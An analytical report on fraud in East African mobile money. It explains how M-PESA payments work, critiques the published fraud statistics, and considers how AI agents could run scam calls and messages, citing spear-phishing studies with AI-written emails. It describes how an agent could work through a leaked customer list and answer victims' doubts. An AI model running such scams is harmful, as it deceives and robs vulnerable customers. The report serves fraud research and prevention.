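# AI agents and fraud in mobile money: how attacks could scale and what limits them

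## How mobile money works and where fraud enters

Mobile money is a payment service that runs over the phone network. Customers do not need a bank account. They keep a balance under their phone number, send money to other numbers from a menu on the phone, and exchange their balance for cash at small shops that earn a commission from the phone company. The best-known service is M-PESA, which the phone company Safaricom launched in Kenya in 2007. In much of East Africa, M-PESA and its competitors are now the usual way to pay a relative, a market trader or an electricity bill.

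Mobile money attracted thieves as it attracted customers. Much of what they do takes no technical skill. They phone people and pose as company staff, text them about a prize, or open an account with a stolen identity card. AI agents can now hold a conversation and carry out tasks with many steps, so some of this work no longer needs a person. How much of it they can do depends on how a payment travels and which steps require someone to show an identity card in person at a shop.

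### The size of the system

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, surveys the industry every year. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026) lists 2.3 billion registered accounts worldwide for 2025, 593 million of them active within the past month, and 125 billion transactions worth $2.1 trillion. The dollar total counts the same money each time it moves. If someone deposits $10 and sends it on, and the recipient withdraws it, the total rises by $30.

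East Africa had 193 million active accounts and 61 billion transactions worth $806 billion. That is about a third of the world's active accounts but half of its transactions. The average transaction was roughly $13, compared with $17 worldwide. Because these sums are small, a thief who takes typical amounts has to repeat the theft many times, and software could take on that repetition.

Kenya has the largest share of the region's mobile money activity. M-PESA handled 46.4 billion transactions worth KSh 41.7 trillion (about $320 billion) in the year to March 2026, according to the Kenyan business site Khusoko. The GSMA's regional count covers a different twelve months and may define a transaction differently, so comparing the two gives only a rough estimate of Kenya's share. In Ethiopia, where Safaricom also operates, M-PESA had 5.2 million active customers, more than double the number a year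 earlier.

Storchi cites World Bank survey data from 2024 in which 20% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile money account and no other financial account.

### One payment, from cash to cash

Kenya is the best worked example because Safaricom publishes its customer contract. Suppose a woman in Nairobi wants to send KSh 1,500, about $12, to her brother in Kisumu.

To register under Safaricom's *M-PESA Customer Terms & Conditions*, each sibling needed a SIM card that works with M-PESA and had to show an original identity document to a cash agent or a Safaricom shop. A cash agent is a person or shop that takes deposits and pays out cash for the operator, the company that runs the service. Safaricom may also check a new customer's details against government databases. The industry calls these checks KYC, for "know your customer". Each sibling then activated the account with a one-time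 PIN and chose a private PIN. A mobile money account like this, held under a phone number and opened with a PIN, is called a wallet.

The woman starts by depositing cash. She shows her identity document, hands over the notes and signs the cash agent's log book. The cash agent then sends her the same amount of electronic money from the shop's float, which is the cash and electronic money that every cash agent keeps to serve customers. The shop now has more notes and less electronic money. If the shop runs out of electronic money, it has to turn deposits away until it buys more, and if it runs out of notes, it cannot pay withdrawals.

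Her new balance is an entry in Safaricom's ledger, but Safaricom does not own the money behind it. A separate company, M-PESA Holding Company Limited, holds an equal amount in commercial banks, in trust for customers. Cash agents paid that money in earlier, when they bought their float, so a customer's deposit does not change the trust account's balance.

She pays her brother by opening the M-PESA menu and entering his number, the amount and her PIN. The system debits her wallet and credits his at once, and both get a text message with a receipt number. The transfer costs her KSh 23. He then walks to a cash agent in Kisumu, shows his identity document, starts the withdrawal on his own phone with his PIN, and takes the notes, for a fee of KSh 29.

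| Step | Customer | Cash agent | Trust account | Proof of identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Gives notes, gains electronic money | Gains notes, gives electronic float | No change | Identity document |
| Transfer | Sender loses electronic money, recipient gains it | Plays no part | No change | SIM and PIN |
| Withdrawal | Gives electronic money, gains notes | Gains electronic float, gives notes | No change | SIM, PIN and identity document |

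In the middle row, nobody checks a face or an ID card. Safaricom treats every correct PIN entry as made by the wallet's owner and every transaction that follows as valid, so anyone with the SIM and the PIN can transact as the owner.

### Menus, limits, banks and loans

Most customers reach the service without the internet. They use a menu stored on the SIM card or dial a short code (*334# in Kenya) that opens a text menu over the phone network, a technique called USSD that works on the cheapest handsets. Safaricom's consumer app had 6.6 million active users in the year to March 2026, according to Khusoko, while Citizen Digital's *Safaricom records Ksh.100B in profits as revenue hits Ksh.414B* reports 41 million active M-PESA users in Kenya. So roughly one customer in six used an app, or somewhat more, because a second Safaricom app also offered M-PESA. Outside Kenya too, USSD is still the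 dominant way to pay merchants by mobile money, according to GSMA's *Beyond USSD*, although nearly as many services offer an app as offer USSD.

A USSD session starts from a particular SIM in a particular phone, and there is no web page where a stranger can try a stolen password. To move the balance, a remote attacker must therefore either get the owner to press the keys or take control of the owner's phone number.

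Limits cap how much a thief can take from any one wallet. Safaricom's *M-PESA Charges* limits the balance and the day's transactions to KSh 500,000 (about $3,850) each, and a single transaction to KSh 250,000. The balance and single-transaction limits still applied in January 2026, according to HapaKenya's *Safaricom M-Pesa charges 2026* (2026). The limits also apply to the thief's own wallets. A wallet that collects from many victims fills up, and it cannot pay out more than the daily limit. A large scheme therefore needs many receiving wallets, each under somebody's name, and Safaricom allows one person no more than five.

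Wallets also connect to banks. Worldwide, customers moved $167 billion from banks to mobile money in 2025 and $163 billion the other way, and Storchi found that both flows had grown by more than a third in a year. In Kenya, a customer can now send the full KSh 500,000 to a bank account in one transfer through PesaLink, the banks' instant transfer network, according to TechCabal's *M-PESA users can now send up to $3,850 to banks with PesaLink*. Thieves can use these links to move stolen money out of a bank through a wallet, or out of a wallet through a bank.

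Mobile money users can also borrow through their wallets. Kenyan payment regulations (Central Bank of Kenya, 2014) prohibit lending, and Safaricom runs its overdraft, Fuliza, with three banks. Tech-ish's *Safaricom FY26 M-PESA results explained* (2026) puts Fuliza's lending at KSh 1.47 trillion over the year, to 17.7 million people. Most mobile money loans are tiny. In 2024, 32% of adults in Kenya had borrowed from a mobile money provider, compared with 22% in Uganda and 6% in Tanzania. Where credit is available, fraudsters can profit from stealing an empty wallet or the identity of someone who has no wallet. They register wallets with lost or stolen identity cards, borrow, and discard the number, and the card's owner learns of the loan from a debt collector.

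### Why a completed transfer is hard to reverse

A mobile money transfer usually skips the clearing and settlement that often leave some time to stop a bank payment. The recipient can spend or withdraw the money seconds after the sender confirms, and under Safaricom's contract a completed transaction is final.

The exceptions are narrow. One applies just before a transfer completes. *Safaricom Launches Feature to Stop Erroneous Transfers*, an older account from CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion, describes a fifteen-second window in which the sender sees the recipient's name and can cancel. This helps senders catch a mistyped digit, but it does less for someone who believes a caller's story and expects to see an unfamiliar name.

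After a payment goes through, the sender can ask for the money back by forwarding the confirmation message to a Safaricom number. In June 2026, Safaricom told customers that if the recipient declines, the sender may have to approach that person directly or go to the police (People Daily, *Safaricom explains steps to take when wrong-money recipient declines MPESA reversal requests*, 2026). Safaricom may also reverse a payment at its own discretion where the customer shows fraud or obvious error, but only if the claim arrives within a month and before the recipient cashes out the money, which a competent thief does within minutes.

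Making payments easier to reverse would help fraud victims but would also expose sellers to fraud. Wambugu (2024), in *Mobile money fraud typologies and mitigation strategies*, lists "reversal fraud" among the industry's problems, in which a buyer pays, takes the goods and then claims the payment back. A trader who has just handed over a sack of maize needs the payment to be final.

Operators sometimes close a route used for fraud altogether. Safaricom stopped letting customers send money to people without an M-PESA account because most of those transfers were associated with fraud, according to Techarena (2025). A thief now needs a registered wallet to receive an M-PESA transfer.

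### The fraud chain

A fraud follows much the same route as an honest payment, with more steps at the start. The fraudster chooses a target, persuades or impersonates them, gains control of a wallet, moves the money, and withdraws it, though many schemes skip a step.

Wambugu, who surveyed fraud specialists and managers across 34 countries for the GSMA, sorts fraud differently, into impersonation, insider fraud, fraud by or against cash agents, and cyber fraud. These categories help an operator decide which department should act, but a single theft can fall into several of them. Wambugu acknowledges this with the example of a deceptive call that yields personal details, which allow a fraudulent SIM swap, which opens a bank account. Ordering the same events by step avoids having to choose one category and lets us ask whether software could carry out each step.

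Finding a target takes little effort. Phone numbers run in sequence, so a fraudster can guess them much more easily than bank account numbers. People who have just made a transaction are better targets. Wambugu describes fraudsters who visit a cash agent posing as company inspectors, copy customers' details from the transaction book, and later call those customers, citing facts only the operator should know.

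The next step is social engineering, which means deceiving a person into giving up money, a code or access. A fraudster texts a customer that they have won a prize and must pay a processing fee. A caller says the customer's registration needs an upgrade and dictates "codes" that make a payment when the customer enters them. Online sellers advertise land or goods that do not exist. Distance makes all of these scams easier, because the victim never sees the fraudster.

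Fraudsters gain control by obtaining the credentials that the ledger accepts as the customer's. In a fraudulent SIM swap, the fraudster has the victim's number moved to a new SIM card. A fraudster who also has the PIN can control the victim's existing wallet or linked bank account, which is called account takeover. Even without access to the wallet, the fraudster can answer when a bank phones to check a suspicious transfer, and confirm it. Fraudsters can also open a false wallet under a stolen identity or a synthetic one, which mixes real personal data with invented or AI-generated parts.

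Moving stolen money takes seconds. It may pass through several wallets, some belonging to money mules, people whose accounts receive and pass on stolen funds, with or without their knowledge. Withdrawing it as cash is slower and carries more risk of being caught, because someone normally has to show a cash agent a document in person. Cash is still the main way money leaves the system, but less so than before. Storchi reports that in December 2025 customers cashed out 76 cents for every dollar they cashed in, and that bank transfers made up a growing share of outflows.

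In one of Wambugu's cases, employees of an operator and of its software supplier skipped the first half of the chain by creating electronic money with no cash behind it. They didn't need to choose or deceive a customer, or break into a wallet. They sent the money to false wallets and colluding cash agents, and still had to cash it out.

### Who entered the PIN

In authorised fraud, the deceived victim makes the payment and enters the PIN. The prize fee and the imaginary plot of land are examples, and neither requires the fraudster to gain control of the account. In unauthorised fraud, someone else gives the payment instruction, for example after a SIM swap. The call with the dictated codes is a borderline case, since the victim presses every key without knowing that the result is a payment. It counts here as authorised because the victim enters the PIN.

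The distinction matters for prevention because a stronger PIN or a stricter SIM replacement procedure can stop an outsider, but not an owner who has been talked into paying. It matters less for compensation in Kenya, where Safaricom's contract disclaims liability both for deception by another user and for transactions by an unauthorised third party who passes all the identity checks.

### Three levels of AI involvement

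An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as calls, messages or apps. A fraudster who uses a chatbot has to carry out most of those steps himself. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a polite Swahili text about a failed deposit, sends it to a thousand numbers and answers the replies himself. The chatbot has improved his writing, but he still has to read each reply and decide what to say next, so his working hours limit how many victims he can handle.

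Now suppose he gives an AI agent the numbers and the goal. The agent calls people, responds to what they say, records who hesitated and tries them again later. He checks in when money arrives. This is AI-run fraud, in which an AI agent carries out several steps itself. The first case is AI-assisted fraud, in which a person uses generative AI as a tool. The useful test is who or what chooses the next step after the victim replies. Everything else is fraud without AI, including an automatic dialler that plays a recording to thousands of people, because the dialler makes no decisions.

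By late 2026, commercially available AI models can speak in real time, browse websites and operate apps. Working alone or in teams, the strongest often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They cannot show an identity card to a cash agent or carry away banknotes. Their ability to run a scam also does not prove that anyone is using them against mobile money customers. Wambugu's taxonomy names several dozen schemes, none of them defined by AI. This is weak evidence that such fraud is absent, because the taxonomy dates from March 2024 and sorts frauds by the route of attack, so a call from an AI agent would appear under phone scams.

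The same difficulty affects nearly every claim later in this report about AI's share of this fraud. A victim cannot tell from a fluent text message whether a person, a chatbot or an AI agent wrote it, and the operator mostly sees a correct PIN and a payment. Firm evidence has to come from the fraudster's side, for example from seized equipment, an AI company's usage logs or court testimony.

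## What the fraud figures count

Most of the figures that journalists and companies quote as measures of mobile money fraud measure something else. Kenya's central bank counts fraud cases at banks, and a Kenyan government committee counts reports of computer fraud. A credit bureau asks people whether anyone has tried to cheat them, and INTERPOL asks national police forces for their impressions. Estimating how much customers lose from their wallets, and how much of that fraud involves AI, means piecing together numbers collected for other purposes.

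### Bank losses and wallet losses

The Central Bank of Kenya publishes the most detailed series. According to allAfrica's *Kenya: Digital Fraud* (2026), it shows 173 cases of banking fraud in 2023 and 353 in 2024. The amount exposed to fraud rose from about KSh 681 million to KSh 1.96 billion, and losses nearly quadrupled, from KSh 412.5 million to KSh 1.59 billion (about $12 million). Banks saved about 19% of the money at risk in 2024, down from 39% the year before. TechCabal (2025) gives 153 cases for 2023, so one of the two outlets probably misprinted a digit, but the number of cases at least doubled either way.

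The average case in this series cost KSh 4.5 million in 2024, nine times the most that one M-PESA wallet may hold. The series does not include losses such as KSh 3,000 sent to a caller with a story about a failed deposit, because no bank lost money.

About half of the 2024 losses, KSh 811 million, fell under mobile banking, up from KSh 182 million in 2023. Mobile banking customers use a phone to reach an ordinary bank account, which does not count as mobile money under the GSMA definition that Wambugu applies. Mobile money can still be involved when a thief empties a bank account into mobile money wallets and has money mules withdraw the cash. Wambugu classes this as bank fraud with mobile money as the conduit, and 55% of the professionals in her survey encountered such cases at least once a month. The bank then reports the loss, while the operator that carried the money may have no loss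 to report.

The central bank's numbers have also been copied incorrectly. Intelpoint's *Kenya's mobile banking fraud in 2024 exposed KES 981.7 billion* changed millions to billions throughout, giving total losses of KSh 1.6 trillion. That would equal one shilling in every 26 that M-PESA moved in a year. The error doesn't affect Intelpoint's percentages, because both numbers in each division are a thousand times too large.

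Njaaga's *Banks lose Sh1.9bn to fraud as mobile money scams rise* gives the most recent total for wallets, reporting mobile money fraud losses of KSh 1.09 billion for eleven months of 2026. It is unclear who compiled this total, whether it covers every operator, and whether it includes authorised fraud. These gaps are serious because a count of account takeovers alone would miss the prize scams and fake sellers that a count of all complaints would include. Njaaga's figure for banks, KSh 1.9 billion in 2025, also needs some caution. It would fit a continued rise from 2024, but it is also close to the KSh 1.96 billion that the central bank listed as exposed in 2024, and somebody may have confused the two.

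### Cases in which mobile money appears

Kenya's National Computer and Cybercrimes Coordination Committee reviewed 102 reported cases of computer fraud from February to July 2026. Mobile money was the payment method or the destination of the money in 51 of them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Mobile Money Features in Half of Reported Fraud Cases* (2026). The committee classified only 19 cases (18.6%) as mobile money fraud. It classified another 16 as investment and foreign-exchange schemes and 12 as cryptocurrency schemes.

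Both numbers are sound, but they count different things. Suppose a man sends KSh 20,000 through M-PESA to a fake currency trader. His case belongs among the 51 because he paid by mobile money, and presumably among the 16 investment schemes rather than the 19. Press coverage can blur this distinction. *Mobile money fraud tops cases reported in first half of 2026* (Moses Kinyanjui, 2026) leads with the 51 cases, but its headline fits the 19.

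Diarra (2026), in *New Financial Scams Sweep Kenya as Authorities Watch*, gives a third share for roughly the same months, attributing 58% of Kenya's reported cybercrime incidents in the first half of 2026 to mobile money fraud. Diarra also reports that incidents as a whole rose by 67%. It is again unclear who counted these incidents and by what definition. A writer can therefore cite a published figure of 19%, 50% or 58% for Kenya in 2026. The committee evidently sees the problem, since it asked for fraud data to be classified more consistently.

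The committee's monthly numbers also rose steeply. It received 70 of the 102 cases between May and July. That could mean there was more fraud or that more people knew where to report it, and the number of reports doesn't show which.

Kenya's Communications Authority, whose response team monitors computer networks, reports much bigger numbers. The Standard's *Alarm as more Kenyans fall victim to online scam, mobile money fraud* reports 3.4 billion "cyber threats" in the first three months of 2026, and the team later reported 2.3 billion for a quarter, about 30% fewer than in the quarter before. Many of these events are malware or repeated attempts to guess passwords. Network monitoring doesn't detect a phone call from someone posing as a Safaricom employee, so these counts don't show whether wallet fraud is rising or falling.

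### Ghana and Tanzania at second hand

There is less evidence on fraud losses outside Kenya. In its yearly assessment of cybercrime in Africa, INTERPOL (2026) reports that mobile money fraud losses in Ghana were $1.3 million in the first quarter of 2025. It cites a Ghanaian news outlet, The Fourth Estate, though the Bank of Ghana's fraud reports would be a better source. If the figure covers all customers, losses at that rate would be about $5 million a year, in the same range as Kenya's KSh 1.09 billion ($8.4 million).

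For Tanzania, INTERPOL reports a 19% fall in fraud attempts after the country enforced SIM registration more strictly. This figure counts attempts, not losses, and fraudsters could steal more money with fewer calls by choosing better targets. It is also unclear whether registration caused the fall, because INTERPOL cites a Tanzanian newspaper article whose headline credits better awareness and reporting instead. Better reporting would normally raise the number of reported attempts, so the fall is mildly encouraging, but it can't be attributed to any one measure.

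INTERPOL also says that SIM-swap fraud in Tanzania and Rwanda followed patterns "similar" to Kenya's, but it gives no numbers. The comparison adds little because the Kenyan pattern is based on a mistake, described below.

### From losses to a loss rate

A total means more once someone divides it by the value that customers moved. The calculation is simple:

loss rate = money lost to fraud ÷ value transacted over the same period

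The KSh 1.09 billion in fraud losses is 0.0029% of KSh 38.2 trillion, which is eleven twelfths of M-PESA's KSh 41.7 trillion for the year to March 2026. Fraud therefore took about KSh 3 of every KSh 100,000. The periods do not quite match, and the losses may include those of M-PESA's smaller competitors, but neither problem changes the order of magnitude.

The choice of denominator changes the loss rate more. Youverify, a company that sells identity checks, puts the value of M-PESA transactions in 2025 at KSh 83.7 trillion, almost exactly double what M-PESA reports. Somebody may have counted every transfer twice, once for the sender and once for the recipient. Maureen Kinyanjui's *Kenyans lose Sh29.9 billion to cybercrime in three months, new report shows* gives about KSh 6.45 trillion a year for all mobile money, less than a sixth of what M-PESA alone reports. That figure probably covers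 only transactions at cash agents. Dividing the same losses by it raises the loss rate to KSh 18 per KSh 100,000.

Trends have the same problem. Kajilwa, in *Why banks are slowly winning the turf war against mobile money*, reports that Kenyan mobile money transactions fell by 30% in 2025 as people moved away from channels that rely on cash agents. If losses had stayed constant, the loss rate would have risen by 43%, which a careless reader would have mistaken for a surge in fraud.

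Wambugu used a different method and got a higher rate, 0.03% of transaction value. The professionals in her survey estimated that mobile money providers lose an average of $1.06 million a year each. She compared that with average transactions of $4 billion per service, which she calculated by dividing the industry's $1.26 trillion of transactions in 2022 by 315 services. But the two averages describe different groups. The loss estimate comes from people in 34 countries with sizeable mobile money markets, while the $4 billion average includes every small service in the world. If the respondents had larger services in mind, the true rate is lower.

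Kinyanjui's headline figure, the highest by far, is an estimate by the survey company GeoPoll that Kenyans lost KSh 29.9 billion to cybercrime in three months. It covers every kind of cybercrime, so it can only serve as an upper limit for mobile money losses. Estimates of this type usually scale up respondents' reported losses to the whole population, so a few people who report very large losses can move the total by billions.

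| Losses counted | Value transacted over the same length of time | Lost per 100,000 transacted |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan mobile money fraud, 11 months of 2026: KSh 1.09 billion | All M-PESA transactions: KSh 38.2 trillion | 3 |
| The same losses | Narrower count of mobile money: KSh 5.9 trillion | 18 |
| Average provider in the GSMA survey: $1.06 million a year | Average mobile money service, 2022: $4 billion | 27 |
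| All cybercrime in Kenya, survey estimate for three months: KSh 29.9 billion | All M-PESA transactions: KSh 10.4 trillion | 287 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about a hundred, and variation in what people report explains much of the gap.

### How much goes unreported

If victims report only a fraction of what they lose, the true loss rate is the measured rate divided by that fraction. For example, if they report a tenth of their losses, a measured rate of KSh 3 per KSh 100,000 implies a true rate of KSh 30 per KSh 100,000.

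Household surveys suggest that the missing part is large. Youverify reports that 9.8% of mobile money users lost money in 2024, according to FinAccess, Kenya's national survey of how people use financial services. If that rate holds for the 32 million monthly M-PESA users that Youverify counts, about 3.1 million people lost money. A year's losses at the rate Njaaga reports would average about KSh 380 ($3) per person. Some thefts are that small, but police described a victim in February 2025 who lost KSh 250,000, and relatively few losses of that size would account for the whole total. The comparison is rough, because the survey is two years older than the loss figure and respondents may have included losses from earlier years. Even so, the survey and the loss total are hard to reconcile unless most losses are missing from the total.

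Victims have good reasons not to report fraud. Wambugu notes that individual losses are small by the standards of bank fraud, that police may not take them seriously, and that few victims pursue a case to its end. In her survey, 71% of respondents called law enforcement ineffective. A customer who entered the PIN herself has even less to gain from reporting, since Safaricom disclaims liability. Underreporting also affects operators' counts, because 96% of providers in the survey detected fraud through customer complaints. Fraud that customers do not notice, or are ashamed of, can be missing from an operator's count and from every figure based on it.

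It is harder to say how large the correction for unreported fraud should be. The anonymous website ScamWatchHQ claims that only 8% of Kenyans filed an official complaint, which would suggest multiplying reported cases by about twelve. But the site is a weak source, and the 8% may refer to people who were targeted rather than people who lost money. INTERPOL's figures for Africa suggest a similar ratio, with $484 million in reported cybercrime losses in 2025 compared with an estimated total of at least $5 billion in damage. People report large losses more readily than small ones, so the share of money that goes unreported is probably smaller than the share of cases.

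Kenya's true loss rate therefore seems more likely to be in the tens of shillings per KSh 100,000 than the measured KSh 3. At KSh 30, Kenyans would lose about KSh 12.5 billion a year, or KSh 4,000 for each of the 3.1 million victims in the survey, which is a plausible loss from a successful phone scam. This is still a guess, based on a loss total of unknown origin.

Overcounting happens too. Wambugu found that many customers called any scam "mobile money fraud" if they had paid through an electronic wallet or app. Some surveys count fraud attempts rather than losses. The credit bureau TransUnion found that 77% of Kenyan consumers faced a fraud attempt in the second half of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Nearly Eight in 10 Kenyans Face Fraud Attempts* (2026). That figure counts people who deleted a scam text the same as people who lost their savings.

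### The 327% rise and the 123,000 SIM cards

INTERPOL reports that SIM-swap fraud in Kenya rose by 327% in 2025, that criminals obtained more than 123,000 fraudulent SIMs, and that they stole about $3.8 million from mobile wallets. Each figure has a different origin, less alarming than the epidemic readers might infer from the three together.

For all three, INTERPOL cites an article by the Kenyan broadcaster Capital FM. According to the version republished by allAfrica, *Kenya: Safaricom SIM Swap Fraud Investigations Up 327pc* (2025), Safaricom opened 47 investigations into SIM-swap fraud that year, up from 11 the year before, which gives the 327% rise. These are company investigations, each of which might cover a single swap or a whole ring, and a company that looks harder for fraud will open more.

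Safaricom's other figures in the same article make even the rise in investigations less certain. Investigations into breaches of policy and procedure involving unauthorised access fell from 92 to 57, so the combined total for the two categories barely changed, from 103 to 104. One kind of case may have increased while the other decreased, or Safaricom may have recorded similar cases under a different category.

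The figure of 123,000 SIM cards appears in a Kenyan police statement of February 2023, but not in the article. KICTANet's *Fuliza loses close to Sh 500 million to scammers* reproduces the statement for a Kenyan mailing list on technology policy. Detectives had arrested eight men accused of defrauding Fuliza, Safaricom's overdraft service. The police said that over 123,000 new phone numbers had signed up for Fuliza and taken loans in January 2022, and that the SIM cards then went dead. Pulse Live's *DCI uncovers Sh500 million Fuliza fraud, 8 suspects arrested* repeats the police account without independently confirming it.

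The loss also matches INTERPOL's figure. Police put it at close to KSh 500 million, or about $3.8 million at the 2025 exchange rate. Matches on both the number of SIM cards and the dollar amount are unlikely to be chance, so INTERPOL's figures very likely describe the Fuliza case, which happened three years earlier. It is unknown who combined them with the 327% figure.

The difference in the type of fraud matters more than the difference in date. The suspects allegedly registered new lines under false identity numbers and borrowed on them. This was not a SIM swap, because they didn't move anyone's phone number to a new SIM, and the money came from a loan product rather than customers' balances. The loss averages about KSh 4,000 per line across the 123,000 lines. INTERPOL goes further elsewhere in its report, describing Kenya as "detecting" the 123,000 cards in 2025. The Standard and other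 outlets have since reported INTERPOL's findings to Kenyan readers.

The figures show only that investigations at one company rose from 11 to 47. SIM-swap fraud in Kenya may well have grown in 2025, but these figures are not enough to establish that.

### The 55% of cybercrime that involves AI

INTERPOL also writes that 55% of cybercrime cases in Africa in 2025 involved AI in some capacity, "47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently". A single case cannot involve AI occasionally, so the 55% does not appear to be a share of cases.

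The percentages come from a survey that INTERPOL sent to 49 African member countries, of which 36 replied. Countries could answer that they observed AI in cybercrime frequently, occasionally, rarely or never, or that they were not sure. Seventeen of 36 is 47%, and three of 36 is 8%. INTERPOL's other survey percentages also fit a base of 36. For example, the 97% of countries that reported mobile money fraud is 35 of 36. So the 55% almost certainly means that 20 countries chose "occasionally" or "frequently".

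A country could answer "occasionally" after seeing AI in two cases out of a thousand, so the answers can't be converted into a share of cases. Adding the two categories together also hides that only three countries chose the stronger one. The question covered all cybercrime, including extortion with faked intimate images, where AI is easy to spot. Mobile money fraud may involve AI far less or far more often than cybercrime as a whole.

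The respondents were also not well placed to judge AI's role in fraud. INTERPOL reports that only 22% of digital forensic units have a working knowledge of AI-driven threats. Untrained investigators will miss fluent messages that a model wrote, but they may also blame AI for anything unusually polished. In East Africa, only 56% of countries answered the survey.

The 97% figure also became easier to misread when it was repeated. INTERPOL wrote that 97% of responding countries reported mobile money fraud. The Standard called mobile money fraud "the most prevalent scam at 97 per cent", which a reader could easily take as a share of all scams.

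### The 90% for identity fraud

The GSMA's ranking of fraud types lists identity fraud at 90%, social engineering at 88%, insider fraud at 87% and SIM-swap fraud at 79%. These percentages add up to far more than 100, so they cannot be shares of a single total, but people also quote the ranking as if it measured incidents.

Wambugu asked professionals which schemes they considered most prevalent in mobile money and let them name several. On average, they named between four and five of the six schemes in her chart. The exact percentages fit a sample of 52 people, which would mean that 47 named identity fraud, the top answer, and 46 named social engineering, which came second.

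About three-quarters of the respondents were middle or senior managers. About half worked for mobile money providers, and the rest for banks, software suppliers, regulators and others. People in those jobs see fraud that never reaches the police. But the survey had only 52 respondents across 34 countries, fewer than two per country, and it did not measure how often each fraud occurs or how much it costs. It is good evidence that identity fraud and deception are widespread problems in the industry, but it gives no basis for claiming that identity fraud makes up 90% of mobile money fraud.

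The same limit applies to the finding that fraud is increasing, which 84% of respondents believed. That is informed opinion from before March 2024.

### Whether any series separates AI-run fraud

None of these series separates fraud run by AI agents, or even fraud in which a person used a chatbot, from other fraud. The central bank sorts losses by channel and method, such as mobile banking, cards and identity theft. The cybercrime committee sorts by scheme and means of payment, and TransUnion by whether the fraudster texted, phoned or went online. A call from an AI agent therefore falls in the same category as a call from a person, as it does in Wambugu's taxonomy.

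Several organisations draw conclusions about AI anyway. INTERPOL reports that the number of African cybercrime victims rose from 35,000 in 2024 to 87,000 in 2025. It attributes the growth mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen credentials and automated social engineering, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Its reported losses work out at about $5,500 per victim in both years, so total losses grew only because there were more victims. Cheaper, automated scams would produce that pattern, but so would better reporting. The average loss is also more than an M-PESA wallet is allowed to hold, which suggests that ordinary wallet fraud makes up little of this count. INTERPOL also includes a diagram by the security company TrendAI of how criminals might organise a team of AI agents, but gives no number of cases.

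Morris Maina, who heads TransUnion in Kenya, argues that AI is making existing fraud faster, cheaper and more scalable. He may be right, but TransUnion's consumer survey cannot test his claim.

Fraud that uses AI is easier to count when the fraudster leaves a faked recording behind. INTERPOL describes a deepfake video of a prominent Ugandan that promoted a false investment scheme and led to more than $2 million in losses. Investigators could examine the video and establish that a model had made it. The video shows that someone used AI as a tool, but not whether a person or software dealt with the victims who responded.

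The existing figures could also largely miss a surge in AI-run fraud. If AI agents made ten times as many calls and took small sums from a few more people, the central bank's series would not change, because it covers banks, and many of the new victims would not complain. TransUnion's 77% might barely change either, because it measures whether a person met any attempt at all. Someone who used to get one fraudulent call and now gets ten is counted once both times. Surveys of how many calls people received, how long the caller kept talking and how much they lost would detect the increase much sooner, but they would not show who or what was making the calls.

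## Scam calls and messages run by AI agents

Most mobile money scams are conversations that end with the victim making the payment. AI models are good at conversation, so AI agents could replace human scammers at this stage sooner than in other parts of the fraud chain. Since 2024, researchers have tested AI-written messages and AI callers on several thousand people. None of those tests used an East African language, and the largest used email, whereas mobile money scams mostly arrive as calls and texts.

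### Four scams and what an AI agent could do in them

In the "sent by mistake" scam, the victim gets a text that looks like an M-PESA receipt. A stranger then calls, says he sent the money to the wrong number, and begs for it back. No money arrived, so a victim who "returns" KSh 3,000 pays it out of her own balance.

In the fake prize scam, the scammer asks the victim to pay a fee or hand over personal details to collect a reward. In Kenya, the promised reward may now be a higher overdraft limit. *How AI Deepfakes Are Targeting Mobile Money Users* (Wakoba, 2026) describes fake videos in which Safaricom executives appear to announce giveaways or promise to double customers' limits on Fuliza, the M-PESA overdraft.

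The fake customer-care caller claims to work for the operator and reports a problem with the account. He asks for the PIN or a verification code, or tells the customer which keys to press. In the fourth scam, a message from an unknown number claims to come from a relative who has lost a phone or is in hospital. The crudest version gives no name and asks the reader to send the money "to this number" instead. This can work when the message goes to thousands of people, because a few of them were already about to send someone money.

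| Scam | What the fraudster needs to know | The doubt he has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by mistake | A phone number | "My balance hasn't changed" |
| Fake prize or loan increase | A phone number, or nothing if the offer is an advertisement | "Why do I have to pay first?" |
| Fake customer care | A phone number, and ideally a name and a recent transaction | "How do I know you work there?" |
| Relative in trouble | A phone number, and ideally the relative's name | "Why aren't you calling from your own phone?" |

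An AI agent could handle all the conversations with victims in these scams. Given a leaked customer list, it could pick out the people with recent transactions, message each by name, answer the doubts listed in the last column, and call back the next day anyone who hesitated. People would still have to obtain the SIM cards used for the calls and the wallets that receive the money.

AI helps fraudsters least with the opening message, since they could already send one text to thousands of people. It helps more with the replies. If 200 people write back within an hour, one fraudster can talk properly to perhaps ten of them, while software can talk to them all.

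### Finding facts about a target and writing to them

Phishing means imitating a trusted sender to get someone to click a link or give up a password. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could do this without human help. Their tool searched the web for information about each target, built a profile that was accurate in 88% of cases, and wrote a personalized email. The study divided 101 participants into four groups. In the group that received fully automated emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as in the group that received emails written by human experts. The share was 56% for AI emails corrected by a person and 12% for a control group that received ordinary scam emails.

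The journal version appeared in June 2026, but the same click rates were already in a preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), so the models tested are now at least two years old. The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each, so the margin of error on the 54% click rate is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The experiment shows convincingly that tailored AI emails get more clicks than crude spam, but it can't show that AI and human experts are equally good.

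A much larger trial found lower click rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to about 7,700 people at one university as part of its security training. Given only an email address, their software searched the web, summarised what it found and wrote a message, using freely available models on the researchers' own hardware. About 10% of the recipients clicked, compared with 3.7% for generic emails written by an AI model and 4.1% for generic emails written by a person. Emails that a senior security researcher wrote to 100 other people, spending seven minutes on each person, got 24.2%.

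Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect of AI personalisation when they conclude that it almost triples the click rate. Everyone who got a personalised AI email had some public information online, while most recipients of the generic emails did not, and people without a public profile clicked least. Among people with a medium-sized profile, 12.1% clicked the personalised email, compared with 7.2% and 6.1% for the two generic ones, which is closer to a doubling.

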